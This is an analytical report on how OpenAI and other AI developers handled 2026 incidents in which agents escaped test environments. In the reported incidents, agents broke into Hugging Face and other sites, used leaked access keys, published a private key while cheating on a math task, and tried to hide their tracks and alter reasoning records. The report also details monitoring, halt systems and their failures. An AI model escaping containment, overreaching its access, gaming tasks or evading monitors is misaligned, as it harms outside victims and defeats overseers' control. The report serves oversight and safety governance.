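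Once OpenAI decided to stop the model, finding every copy took time. Responders began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. To be sure it has stopped a model, a company needs to be able to list everywhere the model is running.

### Promises, practices and outcomes

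OpenAI announced its response in stages between August and November. The table separates what OpenAI promised, what it now does by its own account, and what later events showed.

| Measure | Announced | Promise, practice or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | 18 August | Practice, apparently complete when OpenAI announced it |
| Monitoring of advanced models that use tools | 18 August | Practice, with one good outcome in September |
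| Pause within 30 minutes unless an alert is false | 18 August | Practice, with one apparent failure in September |
| Clear rules on who can stop and restart a run | 26 August | Promise |
| Second, broader pause | Late September | Practice, from 20 September to 1 October |
| Safety cases for advanced training | 28 September | Mostly a promise at the time; OpenAI had begun to put them in place |
| Reviews before staff or customers use a model | 18 November | Practice |
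| Halt within 35 seconds of an order | 18 November | Practice, but no outcome in a real emergency |

### The August pause

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it named its models in the break-in, describes an earlier case in which the company stopped using a different model, built to work on hard problems for long periods. Staff using the model saw kinds of failure that the usual checks had missed, so OpenAI suspended their access. Before restoring it, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and judged all those they missed to be minor. The sample was small and included only failures OpenAI already knew about, but the company did at least test its fix. Parts of OpenAI evidently knew how to pause a model,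 but the people handling ExploitGym did not stop their work.

One cause of the August pause was the Hugging Face accident. The other was Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pausing internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

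Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended. It described the effects only in general terms, as considerable expense and delays to its research.

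Raymond Arnold doubted that managers would find useful work for people whose project had stopped, but during the pause OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The pause also shows that OpenAI's process could lead to a decision to stop, at least after an accident that the whole industry knew about. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop on a warning that only its own staff had seen, as in June. The announcement also gave no measurable standard that the safeguards had to meet before training resumed, so the people waiting to restart can decide for themselves that enough has changed.

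### Monitoring and the thirty-minute rule

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use involving tools. Simple detectors scan the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat a safeguard.

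OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, or roughly one extra chip for every five. The figure doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing, and it varies a lot between jobs. Still, the extra computing is substantial, and managers may be tempted to cut it when chips are short, as BP cut training at Texas City. The share of computing used for monitoring would therefore be a good leading indicator if OpenAI published it regularly.

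The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, so staff no longer need to show that a run is dangerous before they stop it. But the technical report describes the same responders as having "the option" to end an experiment, which is weaker than an expectation. Responders on call need to know whether they are expected to stop a run or only permitted to.

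An hour is also a long time for software. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend of the break-in. Spread over 48 hours, that is

17,000 ÷ 48 ≈ 350 events an hour

If a response took the full hour, about 350 more events could occur at that pace. OpenAI was therefore also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page.

### The second escape

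On 20 September an internal research model got out of its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the new automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

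The monitoring had clearly improved. In July, agents had been on the internet for about eleven and a half days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The whole escape in September, from start to finish, lasted less than three hours:

(11.7 days × 24) ÷ 2.8 hours ≈ 100

OpenAI therefore ended the second escape about a hundred times faster than the first, and the model did far less harm. This is the best available evidence that any of the August measures worked, but one comparison can't establish a trend, since the models and circumstances differed.

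The shutdown process had not improved as much. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as the planned automatic shutdown suggests, the thirty-minute rule applied and staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The automatic system had failed, and so had the staff meant to back it up. Someone who has just acknowledged an alert may well assume that the shutdown is under way, so the backup may have failed because everyone trusted the automatic system.

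The second pause was broader than the first, covering training, tests and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that its repairs worked and had attacked its own defences again. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted until 1 October.

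### What OpenAI disclosed in September

The pause came amid a series of disclosures. Besides the escape, OpenAI reported in September that agents had used other people's access keys, found online, to obtain data from the US Census Bureau. Agents had also copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site, and a model trying to cheat on a mathematics task had published a researcher's private access key. Australia's government revealed that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on a health statistics website, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The research group Transluce reported another case, an attempted break-in at a US Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

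None of these cases seems to have done as much harm as the break-in at Hugging Face, but they are valuable as near misses. A company that publishes them lets others learn from them, much as INPO does privately for nuclear plants.

The timing of OpenAI's disclosures is less reassuring. The Australian case happened in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI's monitoring was at fault if it discovered the case only while re-examining old records, and its reporting was at fault if it knew earlier. Either way, the victim went about three months without knowing. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI spoke publicly a day after linking its agents to the break-in, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A reporting deadline needs to run from when any employee first sees evidence that an outsider may be affected, because a deadline that runs from an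 investigation's conclusion doesn't limit how long the investigation can take.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, pointed out that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This limits what the number of disclosures can show, because it omits incidents that a company did not notice or did not publish.

### The safety-case guidelines

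On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for what should happen before and during a frontier training run. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI's behaviour is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

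The guidelines ask for evidence about three technical matters: how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the environment contains the model, and how reliably the monitors notice trouble. The operational part sets out who has to do what. Its fullest description is by a Chinese journalist, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. *The case.* The training team writes down why it believes the run is acceptably safe. It has to do this before starting and before continuing.
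2. *The dissent report.* Someone else looks for holes in the argument and writes an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. *The vetoes.* Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can block the run alone.
4. *Accountability.* The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Both count in their performance reviews.
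5. *Inspection.* Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case. Auditors get enough access to check whether its claims are true.
6. *The alert rule.* If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
7. *The pause plan.* If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
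8. *The investigation.* After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause and keep colleagues informed, and employees can apply to see the raw records. OpenAI then publishes its findings and the changes it has made. It tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds a precaution specific to AI. Developers use models to write training material for other models and to grade their work, so one model's flaws can spread to others. The guidelines therefore call for staff to be able to find everything a misbehaving model has contributed to and remove its influence. The Navy faces a simpler version of this problem when it discovers a bad batch of metal and has to find every submarine that contains it.

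This is much closer to an adequate system than anything OpenAI described in August. The dissent report gives people a formal way to raise doubts, so an engineer like Roger Boisjoly would not have to interrupt a meeting to do it. Written objections are also harder to lose than the doubts a manager left out of a spoken summary during Columbia's last flight.

The vetoes are worth less than their number suggests if the people who hold them share the same pressures. Suppose each of three leaders would block an unsafe run half the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is

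1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

If a deadline makes each of them only 10 per cent likely to object, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

All three named leaders work for OpenAI, and the head of research presumably wants the run to succeed. OpenAI's head of safety might be as independent as the Navy's technical authority, but that depends on who sets their pay and who can dismiss them, not only on their right of veto.

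Tying leaders' performance reviews to safety cases gives them a reason to care about the safety argument before something goes wrong. But if incidents count against them, they also have a reason to prefer that nobody finds any. Reviewers could reduce this problem by rating leaders on how quickly they reported and stopped an incident, whatever its cause.

### The guidelines applied to the summer's warnings

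The pause plan would have mattered most of all the guidelines in late May. An agent had been seen on the internet, which contradicted any claim that the environment contained it. Staff should then have paused the affected runs, six weeks before the break-in. But this depends on someone recognising that the observation undermines the safety case and reporting it to a person who can act. A written case makes the problem easier to recognise because it lists what has to remain true. If the list includes "no agent can reach the internet", an engineer who sees one there can tell without special insight that the case has failed.

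The automatic pause would have done less. On 27 June responders answered the alert and investigated it, so the run would have continued. The same is true of the escape in September, when somebody acknowledged the alert in three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. It would be better for the pause to take effect unless a responder records a reason why the run is safe to continue, which a second person could then check.

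The vetoes would not have helped on 27 June either, since senior leaders review a run before it starts or continues, and the on-call staff were deciding in the middle of one. They might have helped on 7 July if restarting the tests had required a new safety case. However, the guidelines mainly concern training, and the break-in happened during a test. Read strictly, the formal safety-case requirement would have covered the training runs in which agents first got out in May but not the tests in July. An adequate rule would be based on the hazard and cover any use of a capable model with tools, whatever the project is called. OpenAI's second pause did cover tests.

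Most of this was still a plan in September. OpenAI said it was implementing the recommendations and expected them to change. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, it had fewer of the people who had worked on them because it had recently dismissed three safety staff, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

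### The halt system of November

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it described on its *Safety* page as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. In July it had needed ten days to find the last running version of one family of models, so a single place to see and stop running models would fix a real weakness.

Nine days later OpenAI described its safeguards for the three stages of research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Models train without a live connection to the internet, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model then stops producing output within 35 seconds.

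At the pace of the Hugging Face break-in, 35 seconds is long enough for three or four recorded events. But the clock starts when somebody gives the order. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff take another 30 to decide, the halt itself accounts for about 1 per cent of the delay:

35 ÷ (1,800 + 1,800 + 35) ≈ 0.01

In September the system took up to 15 minutes to raise the alert, and a person answered it in three. If that person had ordered a halt at once and the new halt system had worked, the escape would have ended in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. A faster halt is a large improvement when the old halt system fails, but it makes almost no difference when the delay comes from people deciding what to do, as it did in June.

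The automatic stop matters more, because nobody has to decide to trigger it. It is also the kind of safeguard that failed on 20 September. To know whether it works now, outsiders would need results from surprise drills: how many runs OpenAI tried to stop, how many stopped, and how long the slowest took. By the calculation used for Texas City, even 59 successful drills in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 5 per cent, and only if the drills resembled a real emergency.

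### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic also admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Several companies with different staff and different models had found that their test environments could not reliably contain an agent working persistently to finish a task, so the weakness is unlikely to have come from one careless team at OpenAI.

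The companies may not be equally safe, but the number of organisations affected, three against one, is not enough to rank them. That total depends on how large each break-in was and how hard the company looked for others. OpenAI found some of its cases by rechecking old records with better monitors, and a competitor that searched less thoroughly would have less to disclose.

Three intervals would be easier to compare than the number of incidents: how long agents were outside containment before anyone noticed, how long the company then took to stop them, and how long the victim waited to be told. A company can hardly shorten the first two without improving its monitors and the people who respond to them. At OpenAI, the time from a model's first unauthorised internet access to the alert that led staff to act fell from eleven and a half days in July to 15 minutes in September. However, the July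 figure is nearly eight weeks if counted from the team's first sighting in late May, and only the company's own staff could have known that.

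## Who checks: auditors, regulators and staff who speak out

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's pauses, monitors and halting tools comes from OpenAI. Other AI developers also describe their own safeguards, and outsiders have to judge which of them would work in an emergency. A company's statement is weak evidence if a company without the safeguard would probably say the same thing. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers can really halt a training run within a minute, and that 95 per cent of those say so in public. Of the developers that can't, 80 per cent say so too, perhaps because they have a written procedure and believe it works. The chance that a company making the claim can do it is

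0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Reading the claim has raised the chance only from 50 to 54 per cent. Suppose instead that an outsider orders a surprise halt, which 95 per cent of the capable companies pass and 20 per cent of the others pass by luck. After a pass, the chance is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

### Twelve safety frameworks and their scores

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will look for dangerous abilities in their models and what they will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept the promise, while another six had not published one.

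The researchers, at an organisation called SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion, for 780 scores in all. A company got 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the practice, 50 per cent for a reasonable description with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for each score.

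| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company could reach 54 per cent just by copying the best of what its competitors had written. The gap is widest in governance, even though banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible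 for risk.

The combined score also shows that the companies tend to omit the same things. If each framework had an independent 18 per cent chance of meeting any given criterion, the chance that at least one of the twelve would meet it is

1 − 0.82¹² ≈ 0.91

The real figure, 54 per cent, is far lower. The comparison is rough because companies could get partial credit, but all of them omitted some of the same commitments, such as a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

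The scores measure the quality of companies' written frameworks, not whether companies follow them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company with good habits and a short framework would score badly. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold so high that no model would cross it in time. The researchers disclosed one conflict of interest. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

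Companies also revise their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. In February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained the change.

### Risk culture on paper

Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies' culture, using only the text of their frameworks. They looked for commitments from leaders, habits that make staff aware of risk, and protection for people who raise concerns. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk awareness. The last column of the table lists what an outsider could ask for to check some of the better answers.

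| Company | What the framework offers | Score | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Regular safety drills, and attention to risk in engineers' daily work | 75% for risk awareness | Dates and results of the drills |
| xAI | Possible surveys of employees about future developments | 50% for risk awareness | The questions, the answers and what managers changed |
| Anthropic | Compulsory security training | 50% for risk awareness | What staff do when they receive a fake malicious e-mail |
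| Anthropic | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation | 90% for speaking up | How many people reported something, and what happened to them |
| OpenAI | A whistleblower policy without a promise not to retaliate | 25% for speaking up | The same |

xAI also earned half marks for its leaders' attitude, partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". Any company could write that. Drills can also exist only on paper, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery.

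### What Boeing's staff knew about its safety procedures

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the plane but had left much of the checking to people who approve designs on its behalf while employed and paid by Boeing.

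The FAA gave these employees more of the work as the project went on. Meanwhile, Boeing changed MCAS so that it also operated at low speeds and could move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did the FAA's work. Congressional investigators later reported that 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

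Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing, and a panel of experts reported to the FAA in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, then carried out seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. Boeing's documented safety management system followed international and FAA guidance, but many employees showed no knowledge of its purpose or how it worked when interviewed. Boeing kept changing its procedures and training, which confused them. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and some people doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised to protect the employees who did the FAA's work, but managers could still punish them through pay decisions and layoff rankings.

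Someone who scored only the documents would probably have given Boeing high marks. Interviews can uncover this kind of gap quite cheaply. Suppose an auditor asks ten randomly chosen engineers at an AI company what they would do if they saw an agent on the internet without permission. If 30 per cent of the engineers don't know, the chance that all ten give the right answer is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The auditor would therefore find the problem about 97% of the time. A team at OpenAI faced this situation in late May 2026, and training continued.

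### What a frontier AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, proposes that outside experts verify a company's claims about safety and security using information that the public can't see. These experts would examine the whole company, including its computer security, how its leaders make safety decisions, and the models that only its own staff use.

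Internal models matter because companies often run them with fewer safeguards. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told journalists that internal models hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing. Chan added that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have actually used the model.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. An auditor at a higher level sees more and takes less on trust.

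| Level | What the auditors can see and conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about one system | The best existing practice, proposed as a minimum for all frontier AI |
| 2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
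| 3 | They assess all the relevant systems and processes, and take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and subject, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, the training process, the company's use of computing power, and records of its decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

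Brundage and his co-authors propose that auditors assess culture and governance in depth from time to time, because they expect both to change slowly. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and expire if one of them stopped being true, much as the US Navy requires new evidence after a mechanic opens a certified pipe. But within days of a colleague losing her job, for example, staff can become afraid to speak up. An auditor who had interviewed them the month before would need to interview them again.

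Payment is a difficulty because the company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Suppose one auditor in five would approve a weak company, and the company can sound out five before it hires one. The chance that at least one of them is lenient is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The proposal therefore calls for standard contracts that make this harder, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Boards and executives would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary.

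### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord had four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

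The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Each must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that reviews by company boards are also due in January. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the Accord has no penalty for missing a date.

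The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This could work well if the auditors help to write demanding standards. But each company could also choose a lenient auditor and then argue for the standards that auditor already applies. The companies have only 28 days to find auditors, and Brundage and his co-authors say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality.

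Auditors who monitor only models could miss most of what went wrong in OpenAI's response to the summer's warnings. They would also have to examine how staff pass on a warning and whether staff feel free to act on it.

### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, dates from September 2025 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework must cover models used only inside the company. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, so it could no longer quietly drop a promise. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

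SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but it does require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The definition of these incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also count, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' behaviour met the deception criterion. It might have. Sam Manning of GovAI said in Gioino's report that the agents had been trying to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning. A law meant to reveal danger early should require developers to report such a break-in whether or not it meets that criterion.

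A company can sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act to show that it is meeting its legal duties. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents by set deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI spoke publicly one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face, so a report sent that day would have met the deadline, even though its staff had seen agents on the internet in May.

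The European code is more practical about culture than most of the companies' own documents. It suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey showing that staff understand the framework, know where to report a concern and feel comfortable doing so. The Boeing panel learned most from questions of this kind. But a company still chooses how to run the survey, and staff may not believe that it is anonymous.

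### The case for letting companies check themselves

A company's own engineers know its systems best, and they are there when something goes wrong. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because it could not employ enough specialists to check every part of every plane, and American airlines became extremely safe during the decades it did so. Governments would have even more trouble hiring experts in frontier AI, who can earn far more at AI companies. Rules also take time to write, and a detailed rule about this year's models may be useless for next year's.

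Outside checks can make companies less candid, which is the reason nuclear operators give for keeping their peer inspections private. SB 53 may discourage clear promises in a similar way. A company that promises to halt a run within a minute can be fined for taking two, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to respond "as appropriate". Lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording unless the law also specifies what the framework must contain.

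Companies have some reason to be careful without anyone forcing them, because accidents are expensive and embarrassing. OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026 without a legal order, and it found several of its own incidents by checking old records with better monitors.

Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that under a voluntary system each company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the order of events supports their argument.

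An accident can also harm people outside the company, and one worse than the break-in at Hugging Face could harm people who had never used an AI model. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such accidents, even if its managers are honest and competent.

These arguments support letting companies do most of the daily checking, but not letting them decide what outsiders may see. An auditor who chooses the logs, the drill and the engineers to interview can use the company's expertise without relying on its self-assessment.

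### David Robinson's resignation

Until such audits are common, much of the best information about a company's habits will come from people who work there. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

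Robinson argued that OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products, finding problems and fixing them. He thought that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

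*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson described his colleagues as smart and hard-working but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. This is very close to the distinction between excellence and adequacy. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, Robinson had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. OpenAI may have employed such people without his meeting them, but he worked on safety for years, and if they were there, they had little part in his work.

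OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. These are real measures, and OpenAI had paused training only two weeks before. But they don't fully address Robinson's complaint that the company waits for a failure before adding a safeguard, since both of the year's pauses came after models had got out.

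Robinson's criticism is especially relevant to the scoring of documents because he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. The framework earned the second-highest score of the twelve, but he did not think the company was careful enough.

A resignation essay is one person's account. Some readers online thought that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold, which would be useful to know but would not settle whether Robinson was right. Someone with access to launch schedules and review records could check whether reviewers had enough time before each of those 12 releases, and whether a review had delayed any of them.

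### Three dismissals

Two days before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

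The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Koch report their accounts:

- *Korbak* had been a contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
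- *Balesni* was working with several companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable by people. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups.
- *Wang* said she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

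Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described what the three shared or which rule they broke. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can sincerely want to improve safety and still break a reasonable rule. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who had left in July, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he thought that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the type of information. OpenAI could let an independent person read the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

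The dismissals could make audits less useful even if they were justified. The three warned that OpenAI's messages about them had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how much she may safely tell the next evaluator, so she will probably say less. A company that wants auditors to learn the truth needs a written rule on what staff may tell them, and a promise that nobody will lose their job for following it.

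SB 53 gives such employees only partial protection. It covers staff who assess or manage the most serious risks, and lets them report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Under the Accord, companies will hire private auditors, so staff will also need protection when they answer those auditors honestly.

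### Warnings across the industry

Other insiders at several leading AI companies had also warned about catastrophic risks in the weeks before Robinson's essay appeared, according to Constantin. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed the plan. In the week of the essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is better evidence than a written promise because it shows that failed tests can stop a release.

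Public warnings do not show how common such fears are, since the people who speak out are not a random sample of the staff. They also do not show how many employees have seen worrying test results themselves and how many have only heard about them from colleagues. An outside auditor could find out both within weeks through an anonymous survey. The auditor could then compare the answers of people who ran the tests with those of the executives who decide whether to release the models, as the Boeing panel compared managers with their staff.

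## What the cases require of an AI developer, and how far they transfer

In almost every accident described so far, somebody inside the organisation saw the danger in time, but nothing obliged anyone to stop. Engineers at Morton Thiokol saw the danger before Challenger's launch, managers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard knew they had left most of Thresher's joints untested, and a team at OpenAI saw an agent on the internet six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the practices an AI developer needs are ways to ensure that a warning changes what people do, even when acting on it is expensive.

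### Eight practices and their tests

A company can describe all eight practices below in a policy document without following any of them. Each test in the table therefore relies on evidence that is hard to produce without following the practice.

| Practice | Case that supports it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping conditions written in advance | OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge in the middle of a test whether an alert justified a halt | Give an outsider the conditions and the old logs. Can she tell when work should have stopped, and did it stop then? |
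| Stop-work authority that people have used | In one English intensive care unit, a nurse could interrupt any doctor who broke sterile technique, and infections fell to zero | Ask for the last five stops by junior staff, including false alarms, and what happened to each person afterwards |
| Burden of proof on going ahead | Before Challenger's launch, engineers had to show that the seals would fail | Find a decision where the evidence was inconclusive. Did the work wait? |
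| Independent technical authority | Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager cannot waive a technical requirement | Ask for a refusal that delayed a project, and find out who sets the authority's pay and budget |
| Near-miss reporting without punishment | Staff at Texas City left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences | Follow several reports from the people who sent them to the changes that resulted |
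| Leading indicators | BP watched its injury rate while leaks increased | Recheck a random sample of the records, and ask what happened the last time a figure passed its limit |
| Evidence-based control of changes | The US Navy requires new evidence whenever a mechanic opens a certified pipe | Pick a recent change to a model's permissions and ask what evidence staff had before it took effect |
| Outside inspection with consequences | INPO could not stop the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but the NRC could | Ask for an unwelcome finding and what the company had to do about it |

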